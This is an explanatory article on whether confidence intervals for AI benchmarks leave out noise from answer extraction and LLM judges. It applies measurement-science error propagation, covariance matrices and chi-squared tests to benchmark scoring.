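# Error propagation and AI benchmark confidence intervals: do they omit judge and extraction noise?

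## How a benchmark score and its confidence interval are made

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators give to a model to measure how well it performs in an area such as mathematics or medicine. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. Some evaluators also publish a confidence interval, a range such as "70%, plus or minus 2.8 points", to show how far chance alone could have moved the score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that error bars were mostly missing from question-and-answer benchmarks and named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, now tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results (*Best Practice*, 2026).

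Evaluators normally compute the confidence interval at the end, from a list of passes and fails that several earlier steps produce.

### From a question to a verdict

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a benchmark as a chain of five stages, each working on the output of the one before. They write the score of model m as

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

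The formula starts from the inside with D, the dataset of items. P turns each item into a prompt, I (inference) runs the model to get its response, E extracts and scores the answer, and A aggregates the item scores into one number. A change at any stage can change the score even if the model stays the same. In RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark of 30,000 questions, the software stopped the model at the first line break. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 writes out some reasoning before it answers, so the line break came too early and the recorded response was empty. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish and removed the reasoning before extraction, Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

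Suppose a benchmark question reads, "A buyer pays a 15% deposit on a car that costs $8,000. How much is the deposit?" The answer key holds the string "1200". The model writes three lines of arithmetic and ends with "so the deposit comes to $1,200".

A program now has to find the final answer in this free text, a step called answer extraction. Many extraction programs use a regular expression, a pattern of characters to search for. The program then compares what it found with the key. As text, "1,200" and "1200" don't match because of the comma. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has several ready-made scorers. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, one looks for the key anywhere in the response, another checks a set position such as the end, and a third extracts the answer with a regular expression. The position scorer has an option that strips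 currency symbols and thousands separators and compares the results as numbers. With that option on, the car-deposit answer is marked correct.

When the program finds no answer in a response, a fallback rule determines the score. Inspect's extraction scorers mark the item incorrect (UK AISI, *Scoring Policy*). Other benchmarks' scorers select an answer anyway. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to answer yes or no to whether an industrial part was defective, and replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's official scorer picks the option closest in spelling, so it chose "Yes" and marked the response correct. A stricter scorer would have marked it wrong.

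Many items have no short answer key, or have correct answers that can take too many forms for a string comparison. Evaluators often grade these with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives the question, the response, grading instructions, and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria. The official judge prompt of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, combines extraction and grading in one call. In the version reproduced in *Eigen-Agent* (2025), which used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the judge must copy out the final answer (or write "None" if there isn't one), explain whether it matches the correct answer, and then answer yes or no. The prompt allows a small margin of error for numerical answers. A wrong verdict could come from copying the wrong number out of the response or from comparing the right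 number badly, and the yes or no alone doesn't show which.

The judge's verdict is also text that a program has to parse. When Inspect cannot parse a verdict, it leaves the item unscored and drops it from the average, but it counts a missing answer from the tested model as zero. So with 1,000 items and 10 unreadable verdicts, the reported score is an average over 990 items, whereas with 10 missing answers it would be an average over all 1,000, including 10 zeros.

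Each item now has a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the benchmark score is the mean of these. Some projects add another stage, in which they fit a statistical model to the item results and report a number derived from it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures on tasks that take human experts different amounts of time. The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which that curve crosses a 50% chance of success. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, then turns the votes into ratings, as Arena's *FAQ* describes.

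### The standard error and the 95% interval

Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 items. On another 1,000 items of the same kind, it would probably pass a slightly different number, perhaps 688 or 715. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many such repetitions. Evaluators can estimate it from a single set of items by measuring how much the individual item scores vary.

For pass/fail items the derivation is short. Call the chance of a pass p. An item scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The average of n independent items has a variance n times smaller. The square root of that variance is the standard error, and this is the binomial formula:

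SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators do not know the true p, so they use the observed share of passes. For 700 passes out of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. They then use the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent draws follow a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution. In a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Since 1.96 × 1.45 is about 2.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

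Miller gives a more general version for scores that can fall between 0 and 1, such as partial credit. It replaces p(1 − p) with the sample variance of the item scores, which is the sum of their squared distances from the mean divided by n − 1. With pass/fail scores, the two versions give practically the same number.

Both versions assume that the items are independent draws, which often isn't true. Reading-comprehension benchmarks contain many questions about the same passage, and an error in interpreting the passage may cause a model to fail several of them. Miller recomputed the standard error for one such benchmark, DROP, with the questions grouped by passage, and got 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

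The "95%" in a confidence interval is a property of the method that produces it. Coverage is the share of intervals, over many repetitions, that contain the quantity they are meant to capture. If a hundred teams each drew their own thousand questions and built a 95% interval, about 95 of the intervals should contain that quantity. If only 80 do, the intervals are too narrow. A single published interval either contains the quantity or does not, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

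### What the interval is supposed to contain

Coverage is defined only once someone specifies the target quantity, which is the quantity the interval should contain. Statisticians call it the estimand, and JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the standard reference from a joint committee of international scientific and standards bodies, uses the term measurand.

A benchmark score can plausibly estimate at least two things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The calculation above estimates generalized accuracy. Miller treats the items as a random sample from a large, unseen population of questions, which Anthropic's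 *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to his paper, calls a "question universe". An interval based on this assumption is an item-sampling interval, and it has to account for chance in which questions were selected for the test.

If someone cares only about these particular thousand questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The score can still vary because the model may answer the same question differently on another try, and an evaluator can measure that variation by running the test several times. An interval based only on these reruns is usually narrower. According to NIST, the simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two teams could therefore publish different intervals for the same score and both be right, provided each states which kind of accuracy its interval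 is for.

A score of 70% from an LLM judge may mean the share of answers that this judge, with this prompt, would pass, but most readers will take it to mean the share of answers that are correct. The two shares are equal only if the judge makes no mistakes or happens to wrongly pass as many answers as it wrongly fails.

### Independent and shared error

A carpenter measures 100 planks of similar length to find their average. The carpenter's hand shakes a little, so each reading is about a millimetre too long or too short. Over 100 planks most of these errors cancel, and the average is off by only about a tenth of a millimetre. But if the factory printed the ruler's marks slightly too close together, adding 2 millimetres to every reading, the average would be 2 millimetres too long, even after 10,000 planks.

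The shaky hand produces independent errors, which average out as more planks are measured. The ruler produces shared error, which affects many or all of the readings in the same way, so averaging does not remove it. Their effect on the scatter of the readings matters more for confidence intervals. The shaky hand increases the scatter, so a standard error calculated from the scatter includes that error. It misses the ruler's error, because a bad ruler shifts all the readings together and leaves their scatter unchanged.

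Measurement science similarly distinguishes random error from systematic error. JCGM defines random error as the component that "varies in an unpredictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends on what changes between repetitions. A ruler's fault is constant if the carpenter keeps using that ruler. If the carpenter instead takes a new ruler from a mixed box each morning, the fault changes unpredictably from day to day but is still common to all the planks measured that day. "Shared" describes this kind of error better than "systematic" does, and the same kind can arise when an evaluator replaces one LLM judge with another.

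Benchmarks have both random and systematic error. An LLM judge may pass a borderline answer on one call and fail it on the next, independently of its verdicts on other items, which is random error. An extraction program that cannot handle commas in numbers will fail every correct answer that contains such a number, which is systematic error, at least on items with large numbers.

### Which errors does the formula reflect?

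The binomial formula has only two inputs, the share of passes and the number of items. Nothing in it records how the verdicts came about. Three quite different histories can lead to the same 700 passes out of 1,000:

| Answers that are really correct | Correct answers the judge failed | Wrong answers the judge passed | Passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
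| 720 | 50 | 30 | 700 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 650 | 0 | 50 | 700 | 67.2% to 72.8% |

In the last row, 65% of the answers are correct, which is outside the interval. The judge made more mistakes in the middle row (80 rather than 50), but the share of correct answers there, 72%, is inside the interval.

Evaluation software uses the same calculation whatever the source of the verdicts. Most scorers in Inspect report accuracy and a standard error by default, according to UK AISI. Its *inspect_ai.scorer* reference lists the same standard-error function for the scorer that compares strings and the scorer that calls an LLM judge.

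*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks graded pass or fail on a set of criteria, reports 95% intervals but warns that "they do not propagate judge- or criterion-level uncertainty". Yet the standard error behind those intervals includes a component for variation between repeated runs of a task, which the same passage labels "response/judge variance", so the intervals apparently include part of the judge's noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes more generally that Miller's method accounts for noise from the choice of items and from the model's varying responses, but leaves open the case where a judge with its own behaviour stands between the response and the score.

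An interval computed from the final list of passes and fails may already reflect some of the errors made earlier, in extraction or grading. Whether it does depends on whether the errors are independent or shared and, for some of the choices made in producing the list, also on the quantity being estimated.

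## Error propagation: why an interval from the last stage can be too narrow

Scientists often cannot measure a quantity directly, so they calculate it from other numbers, such as a speed from a distance and a time, or the concentration of a solution from a meter reading and a calibration curve. Each input has some uncertainty, and error propagation is the standard way to work out how uncertain the result is. An analyst who counts only the uncertainty from the last step, and treats the numbers entering that step as exact, can get an interval that is far too narrow.

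### The propagation formula

Suppose a function f turns two inputs, x₁ and x₂, into a result y. If x₁ is off by a small amount δ₁, then y is off by about c₁δ₁, where c₁ is the slope of f with respect to x₁ (the partial derivative ∂f/∂x₁). The term for this slope in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the part of the Guide that covers this calculation, is "sensitivity coefficient". With errors in both inputs, the error in y is roughly c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂, and its square is

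(δy)² ≈ c₁²δ₁² + c₂²δ₂² + 2c₁c₂δ₁δ₂

Nobody knows the actual errors in a given measurement, but their averages over many repetitions have names. If the errors average to zero, the average of δ₁² is the variance of x₁, written u₁². The average of the product δ₁δ₂ is the covariance of the two inputs, written u₁₂. Averaging both sides gives

u²(y) = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂u₁₂

and for any number of inputs

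u²(y) = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair of inputs. The square root of u²(y) is the standard error of the result. The variance terms can only add to it. A covariance is positive if two inputs tend to be too high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if their errors are independent. Covariance can also be written as r₁₂u₁u₂, where r₁₂ is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

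Many people learn the formula without its covariance terms. In *Systematic Errors (2) Working with Systematic Errors*, a lecture for physicists, Barlow (2023) labels the short version "for undergraduates" and the full one "for graduates". He fits a straight line with a slope of 0.105 ± 0.011 and an intercept of 0.983 ± 0.068. The predicted y at x = 20 is 20 times the slope plus the intercept, and the short formula gives it a standard error of 0.23. But a fit that makes the slope too steep usually makes the intercept too low, so the two errors partly cancel (their correlation is −0.886). The full formula accounts for this and gives a standard error of 0.16.

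Covariance can also make the result much less certain. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, then connects them in series to make a 10,000-ohm reference. If the standard is 0.1 ohm too high, all ten resistors are off by 0.1 ohm in the same direction and the total is off by 1 ohm. The short formula, which assumes the ten errors are independent, gives an uncertainty of 0.1 × √10, or 0.32 ohm.

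The derivation replaces f with a straight line near the measured values. This is exact for sums and averages, but it can be a poor approximation when f is strongly curved and the errors are large. JCGM gives extra terms for such cases.

### One calibration factor and 100 readings

A laboratory takes 100 readings of the same quantity. Each is near 100 units and has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 units. A technician multiplies all of them by one calibration factor, estimated at 1 with a standard uncertainty of 1%. An analyst receives the corrected readings and fits a constant to them by taking their average.

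The analyst could estimate the standard error from the scatter of the readings, which gives 2/√100 = 0.2, or enter an error bar of 2 for each reading into the fitting software, which would also return 0.2. Neither calculation includes the uncertainty of the calibration factor. A 1% error in the factor moves all the readings by about 1 unit but changes their scatter only from 2 to 2.02 or 1.98, a change too small to notice.

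The propagation formula needs both inputs, the factor b and the average q of the uncorrected readings. The result is their product, y = bq. Its slope with respect to b is q, or 100, and its slope with respect to q is b, or 1. The laboratory determined the factor in a separate experiment, so the covariance is zero:

u²(y) = 100² × 0.01² + 1² × 0.2² = 1 + 0.04 = 1.04

The true standard error is √1.04, or about 1.02, which is about five times the analyst's figure. The analyst's 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 units either side of the average. That is only 0.38 true standard errors, so with normally distributed error, the "95%" interval contains the true value about 30% of the time.

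Taking more readings makes coverage worse:

| Readings | Standard error from the fit | True standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 1.002 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 1.0002 | 3% |

Taking more readings reduces only the 0.04 in the sum above. The calibration term stays at 1, so the true standard error can never fall below 1 unit. The interval keeps shrinking, even though the average is still off by about as much as before.

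These percentages assume that the laboratory recalibrates for each repetition. If it keeps using one calibration factor that is exactly right, the analyst's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. If that factor is off by 1%, the intervals are centred, on average, five standard errors from the true value and contain it about 0.1% of the time.

The 1% may have come from random error. Perhaps the technician measured a reference object 50 times, got slightly different answers, and averaged them. The errors in those 50 measurements were independent, but the technician then used the resulting factor for all 100 readings, so all of them shared whatever error remained in it. JCGM notes that, in general, a "random" component of uncertainty in one measurement can become a "systematic" component in another measurement that uses its result.

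### The covariance matrix

The analyst can also get the right answer by working directly with the corrected readings, as long as the calculation accounts for the dependence between them. A covariance matrix records that dependence. It has one row and one column for each reading, with the variances of the readings on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else.

Barlow builds the matrix by splitting each reading into a part of its own and a part it shares with the rest, so that x₁ = y₁ + z and x₂ = y₂ + z. If the separate parts have standard deviation σ and the shared part has standard deviation S, each reading has variance σ² + S². Two readings have only z in common, so their covariance is S². In the calibration example σ is 2 and S is 1% of 100, or 1. The corner of the matrix for the first three readings looks like this:

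| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 4 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 | 1 |
| Reading 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 1 |

The variance of an average of n readings is the sum of all the entries divided by n². The full matrix has 100 diagonal entries of 5 and 9,900 other entries of 1, which add up to 10,400. Dividing by 100² gives 1.04, the same as before. In symbols, the variance of the average is

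σ²/n + S²

An analyst who knows about the calibration error might allow for it by widening each error bar from 2 to √5, or 2.24. This adds the shared variance to the diagonal of the covariance matrix but leaves the off-diagonal entries at zero. The standard error rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, and coverage from 30% to 33%, because nearly all of the missing uncertainty is in the off-diagonal entries. The correlation between any two readings is only 0.2, but there are so many pairs that these correlations make the standard error of the average five times larger.

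### When the matrix biases the fit

Using a covariance matrix can also introduce an error. D'Agostini (1994), in *On the use of the covariance matrix to fit correlated data*, considers two measurements of the same quantity, 8.0 and 8.5. Each has an individual error of 2%, and they share a scale error of 10%. A least-squares fit that weights the measurements using the matrix gives a best estimate of 7.87 ± 0.81, lower than both measurements. Peelle described this effect in 1987, and nuclear physicists call it Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle.

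The trouble starts with how people normally fill in the matrix. They take the shared error as 10% of each measured value, which is 0.80 for the lower measurement and 0.85 for the higher one. The individual errors are 0.16 and 0.17. Squaring and multiplying these gives

| | 8.0 | 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.0256 + 0.6400 = 0.6656 | 0.6800 |
| 8.5 | 0.6800 | 0.0289 + 0.7225 = 0.7514 |

For two measurements, the least-squares weight of the first is (V₂₂ − V₁₂)/(V₁₁ + V₂₂ − 2V₁₂), where V₁₁ and V₂₂ are the variances and V₁₂ is the covariance. Here the weight is 0.0714/0.0570, or 1.253. The weights must add up to 1, so the second measurement gets −0.253. The fit therefore subtracts part of the higher measurement, giving 1.253 × 8.0 − 0.253 × 8.5 = 7.87.

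Both measurements are of the same quantity, so a scale error of 10% should move both by 10% of the same true value, whereas a negative weight would make sense if the error moved one further than the other. The 0.80 and 0.85 differ only because random error made one measurement higher. D'Agostini shows that the fit is equivalent to one with a hidden factor that multiplies both measurements but leaves their individual error bars unchanged. Lowering that factor to 0.956 brings the two measurements slightly closer together, which looks like better agreement, and with a 10% scale uncertainty the fit is penalized very little for the change.

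The fitted value is

k = x̄ / (1 + σ_f²(x₁ − x₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where x̄ is the ordinary weighted average (8.23 here), σ₁ and σ₂ are the individual errors, and σ_f is the shared scale error as a fraction. If the two measurements agree exactly, the bias disappears. With n readings that scatter as much as their individual errors predict, the divisor is about 1 + (n − 1)σ_f², so the bias grows with the amount of data. In the calibration example, 100 readings and a 1% scale error would give a divisor of 1.0099 and a fitted value of about 99 instead of 100. With 10,000 readings the divisor would be 2 and the fitted value about 50. The matrix in the calibration example avoids this because it has the same shared error, 1 unit, for every reading.

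D'Agostini came across the effect in real data. CELLO, a particle physics collaboration, was combining measurements of R, a ratio of reaction rates in electron–positron collisions. R was starting to rise at high energies, an early hint of the Z⁰ particle. To check the hint, the physicists fitted a theory without the Z⁰, expecting the fit to get much worse as they added the high-energy points. But they had included a shared 1% error in the covariance matrix. Adding those points lowered the fitted curve and hardly changed the measure of misfit, so the bias masked the disagreement they were looking for.

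One way around the problem is to calculate the shared entries from a common fitted value instead of from each measurement, which gives 8.23 ± 0.83 in the two-measurement example. D'Agostini prefers to leave a shared scale error out of the fit and add it to the uncertainty at the end, as CELLO eventually did. Barlow (2017), in *Combining Experiments with Systematic Errors*, recommends fitting the scale factor explicitly and applying it to the predicted value, not to the data. He simulated 100,000 averages of two numbers whose true value was 1. When he applied the factor to the data, the average result fell further below 1 as the scale error grew. Applying it to the prediction removed this bias, although the fit took longer because it had no closed-form solution.

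All of this applies to fits that use the matrix to choose weights. A plain average weights every reading equally, so the matrix affects only its standard error. The usual benchmark score is a plain average over items, so Peelle's puzzle does not affect it.

### Two-step estimators

Economists face a version of the calibration problem when they need a variable that nobody observed, such as people's expectations about future prices. They estimate it with one model and then use the estimates as data in a second. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, point out that the usual standard errors from the second step ignore the sampling error in the first, so hypothesis tests based on those standard errors are biased even in large samples. In two examples from published research, correcting the standard errors substantially changed the test results.

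The correction, now known by their names, is an application of error propagation. Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, gives it in matrix form as

V₂ + V₂(CV₁Cᵀ − RV₁Cᵀ − CV₁Rᵀ)V₂

V₂ is the variance that the second step reports on its own, and V₁ is the variance of the first-step estimates. C measures how strongly the second step depends on the first-step parameters, and R measures how far the two steps share the same random noise. If each step estimates a single number, the formula simplifies to

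V₂ + (V₂C)²V₁ − 2V₂²CRV₁

The sensitivity coefficient V₂C is how much the second-step estimate changes when the first-step estimate changes by one unit. The middle term is the square of this coefficient times the first-step variance V₁, and the last is a covariance term, which is zero if the two steps use independent data. In the calibration example, V₂ is 0.04, V₂C is 100 and V₁ is 0.0001, so the total is again 1.04.

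Hardin gives an example using data on 100 people who applied for a credit card. The first step predicts each applicant's chance of acceptance from age, income, home ownership and self-employment. The second step uses that predicted chance, along with age, income and monthly spending, to explain how many derogatory reports the applicant had. Correcting for error in the first step raises the standard error for the effect of the predicted chance from 3.66 to 10.83. It also doubles the standard error for monthly spending, even though spending was observed directly, and the spending effect goes from clearly significant (p = 0.001) to not significant (p = 0.106). A different correction, the sandwich estimator, relies less on the models being right. Its standard error for spending is larger than the uncorrected one but smaller than the first correction's, and the spending effect would still pass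 the usual 5% threshold.

Hardin ran simulations in which the models were correct, using samples of 20 to 1,000 observations and 10,000 simulated data sets for each sample size. The 95% intervals with the Murphy–Topel correction contained the true value between 94% and 98% of the time.

The effect of sample size depends on where the first-step data come from. If both steps use the same growing sample, both variances shrink together and the uncorrected interval stays too narrow by about the same proportion. If the first step has a fixed amount of data, its variance stays constant and coverage gets worse as the second step's sample grows, as in the calibration example. An LLM judge is an example of this second case when its error rates are estimated from a few hundred human-graded answers and then applied to thousands of others.

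Error in the inputs can shift the estimate itself, so widening the interval does not always solve the problem. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) deals with regressions in which a model produced the explanatory variable, with a separate error in each observation. Independent errors like these would mostly cancel in a plain average, but in an explanatory variable they flatten the estimated slope, an effect called attenuation. For example, if the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values, the estimated slope in a large sample is only 80% of the true one. The paper finds that when measurement error and sampling error are of similar importance, the usual interval has about the right width but the wrong centre, so its coverage is below the nominal level. The usual method is valid only if measurement error becomes negligible compared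 with sampling error as the sample grows.

### The Guide's rule: combine every known contribution

Laboratories had no common way of stating uncertainty, so in 1977 the international committee responsible for measurement standards asked for one. By early 1979, 21 laboratories had replied to a survey. Almost all of them wanted an agreed procedure, but they disagreed on which one. A working group then produced the recommendation on which the Guide is based. According to JCGM, a laboratory should list every contribution to the uncertainty that it knows of, express each as a standard deviation, and combine them with the propagation formula, including covariances where they matter. The result is the combined standard uncertainty.

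The rule includes sources of uncertainty that repeated readings cannot reveal. JCGM calls an evaluation of uncertainty Type A if it uses the statistics of repeated observations and Type B if it uses any other means, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook or a manufacturer's specification. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees only that a calibration factor is correct to within 1.73% either way, and all values in that range are equally likely. The standard deviation of this uniform distribution is its half-width divided by √3, so the standard uncertainty is 1%. In another of JCGM's examples, a weighing scale displays whole grams. Repeated weighings of the same object could all give the same reading, but the rounding alone would still leave a standard uncertainty of 0.29 grams.

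Some statisticians and physicists have objected to combining the two types in one sum. They hold that probability applies only to repeatable events, and a fixed error in a calibration factor is not one. JCGM answers that probability can also express a degree of belief, so an error of unknown but plausible size can have a distribution too. It accepts that an interval that includes Type B contributions is then not, strictly speaking, a confidence interval, and it avoids the term for such intervals.

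Physicists often report statistical and systematic errors separately. Barlow gives the example of 12.1 ± 0.3 ± 0.4, with the statistical error first and the systematic error second. Combined, they would be ± 0.5. The main reason for separating them is that someone may later want to average this result with another that has the same systematic error, and a single total would not show how much of the uncertainty the two results share.

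In its 2023 introduction to the Guide, JCGM warns against leaving out any source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty, and against ignoring dependencies between inputs without good reason. Laboratories may drop contributions that are too small to matter. In the calibration example, the analyst built the interval entirely from the scatter of the 100 readings. That scatter is the contribution small enough to drop, since leaving it out would only change the standard error from 1.02 to 1.00.

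The same introduction defines measurement in a way that may not cover a benchmark run. The definition includes computational processes and allows the thing measured to be a virtual object, but it also requires comparison with a measurement standard, and the closest thing a benchmark has to one is its answer key. The arithmetic of error propagation applies whether or not a benchmark run counts as measurement.

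The combined uncertainty is not meant to cover every error. If a laboratory knows that its instrument reads 2 units too high, JCGM tells it to subtract the 2 units and include only the uncertainty of that correction, rather than widen the interval to cover the known error. The calculation also excludes mistakes in recording or analysing data and effects that nobody has recognised. If an extraction program cannot read commas, it is better to fix the program than to widen the interval.

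JCGM also warns against counting the same contribution twice. An effect needs a separate term only for the part that does not show up in the scatter of the readings. A benchmark evaluator therefore cannot simply add the judge's total noise to the usual interval.

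## What a chi-squared test can and cannot reveal

An analyst who has fitted a constant to 100 readings can use a chi-squared test to check the fit before publishing it. The test compares the readings' scatter around the constant with the scatter their stated errors imply, and the two should be about equal if those errors are right. It detects some kinds of missing error well, but readings with the calibration error in the earlier example would have been almost as likely to pass as readings without it.

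### Chi-squared and its normal spread

The difference between a reading and its fitted value is the residual. To get chi-squared, the analyst divides each residual by that reading's stated error, squares the result and adds up the squares:

χ² = Σ ((yᵢ − fᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is a reading, fᵢ its fitted value and σᵢ its stated error. If the errors are independent and correctly stated, and fᵢ is the true value, each term averages 1. Fitting pulls fᵢ towards the readings, which makes the sum a little smaller. For a linear fit with P parameters and N readings, the sum averages N − P, the number of degrees of freedom. Reduced chi-squared is χ² divided by that number, so it should be about 1.

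The reduced χ² will rarely be exactly 1, because the readings are noisy. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, note that with normally distributed errors, χ² with K degrees of freedom has a variance of 2K. The reduced χ² therefore has a standard deviation of √(2/K). A constant fitted to 100 readings leaves 99 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 0.14, so anything within two standard deviations of 1, or between about 0.72 and 1.28, is unremarkable.

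In the next three cases, the analyst fits a constant to 100 readings, each with a stated error of 2. The fit gives a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.2.

### Omitted independent noise

Suppose an unsteady power supply adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each reading, and the stated errors don't include it. The variances of independent noise sources add, so the readings have a variance of 4 + 9 = 13. The analyst divides by the stated variance of 4 and gets a reduced chi-squared of about 3.25. This is 16 standard deviations above 1, so the test detects the omission.

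The true standard error is √13/10, or 0.36, so the "95%" interval based on 0.2 contains the true value only 72% of the time. A common correction is to multiply every error bar by the square root of reduced chi-squared. Here that factor is √3.25, or 1.80, which raises the standard error from 0.2 to the correct 0.36 even if the analyst doesn't know where the noise came from.

A smaller omission could go unnoticed. Independent noise of 1 unit would raise reduced chi-squared only to 1.25, which is within the normal spread. But this would do little harm, since the true standard error would be 0.22 instead of 0.20.

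### An omitted shared offset

Now suppose the same error of 3 units arises only once. A technician sets the instrument's zero in the morning, with a standard uncertainty of 3 units, and takes all 100 readings with that setting. Like the carpenter's faulty ruler, a zero that is 3 units too high shifts every reading and the average together, so the residuals do not change:

(yᵢ + 3) − (ȳ + 3) = yᵢ − ȳ

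Reduced chi-squared stays near 1, and would even if the offset were 300. The true standard error is √(3² + 0.2²), or 3.01, and the analyst's interval contains the true value about 10% of the time. Rescaling doesn't widen the interval, because there is no excess scatter.

An analyst who knows about the offset can include it in the covariance matrix, which corrects the standard error but does not make the test any better at detecting the offset. The general form of chi-squared is rᵀV⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and V is the covariance matrix. In this example, the shared variance affects chi-squared only through the sum of the residuals, which is zero because they are measured from their average. Chi-squared is therefore the same whether the analyst enters a shared error of 0, 3 or 300 units, and the readings contain no information about the size of that error.

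A chi-squared test can detect an offset that affects only some of the readings. If the zero shifts by 3 units halfway through, so that the last 50 readings are too high, the reduced chi-squared rises to about 1.57, four standard deviations above 1. Rescaling does little to fix this, because it raises the standard error only to 0.25, while the shift has moved the average by 1.5 units.

### Smoothed readings

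Some instruments smooth their readings before analysis. Suppose independent readings have a standard deviation of 2, and the software replaces each one with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This divides the variance by three, so the smoothed readings have a standard deviation of 2/√3, or about 1.15. If the analyst still uses a stated error of 2, reduced chi-squared is about one third.

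A value that low looks like a sign of overstated errors. The analyst may shrink the error bars to 1.15 or estimate them from the scatter in the first place. Either way, reduced chi-squared is 1 and the fit gives a standard error of 0.115.

But smoothing adds no information. Each original reading, except those at the ends, goes into three smoothed ones with a weight of one third, so the average hardly changes and its standard error is still 0.2. The new interval is too narrow by a factor of √3 and contains the true value 74% of the time.

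The calculation went wrong because it treated the smoothed readings as independent. Adjacent ones have two of their three original readings in common, which gives them a correlation of 2/3. Those two places apart have one in common and a correlation of 1/3. Away from the ends, every reading has two partners of each kind, so the variance of the average is

(4/3)/100 × (1 + 2 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) = 0.04

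which is 0.2 squared.

| Case | Reduced chi-squared | Standard error from the fit | After rescaling to 1 | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing omitted | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Omitted independent noise of 3 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Omitted shared offset of 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.01 |
| Three-point smoothing | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Andrae and colleagues recommend first comparing a histogram of the residuals with a normal distribution. Once the analyst had shrunk the error bars, this would not reveal the smoothing, because a histogram ignores the order of the readings. A plot of the residuals in time order would reveal it, since neighbouring residuals would tend to have the same sign. Neither check would reveal the shared offset.

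### The scale factor and its assumption

An ordinary least-squares fit does not widen its interval when the data disagree. Cowan (2019), in *Errors on Errors*, averages the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a statistical and a systematic error of 1, and gets 10 ± 0.63. Changing the middle value from 10 to 20 moves the average to 12 but leaves the error at 0.63.

Physicists often deal with this by rescaling. They call the square root of reduced chi-squared the Birge ratio, after Raymond Birge, who published a survey of the physical constants in 1929. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2020), a regularly updated compilation of measured particle properties, uses it as a "scale factor" when averaging N experiments:

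S = √(χ²/(N − 1))

If S is 1 or less, the group leaves the average and its error unchanged. Its rule would therefore have left the standard error of the smoothed readings at the correct 0.2. If S is somewhat above 1, the group multiplies the error of the average by S but doesn't change the average. If chi-squared is very large, the group may make an educated guess at the error or publish no average.

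The group reasons that at least one experiment has probably understated its error. Since nobody knows which, it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor, S. Suppose two experiments report 10 ± 1 and 16 ± 1. Their average is 13 ± 0.71, chi-squared is 18 with one degree of freedom, and S is 4.24. The rescaled error is 3, half the gap between the two results, which seems sensible when either could be wrong.

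When several results share the same systematic error, the group averages the results and then adds the error, as CELLO did, rather than relying on the scatter to reveal it.

The method also assumes that all the measurements are of one true value. *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026) raises this point about detector parts that physicists test for traces of radioactivity. If the parts differ, some of the extra scatter comes from those differences, and the measurements' error bars may be correct.

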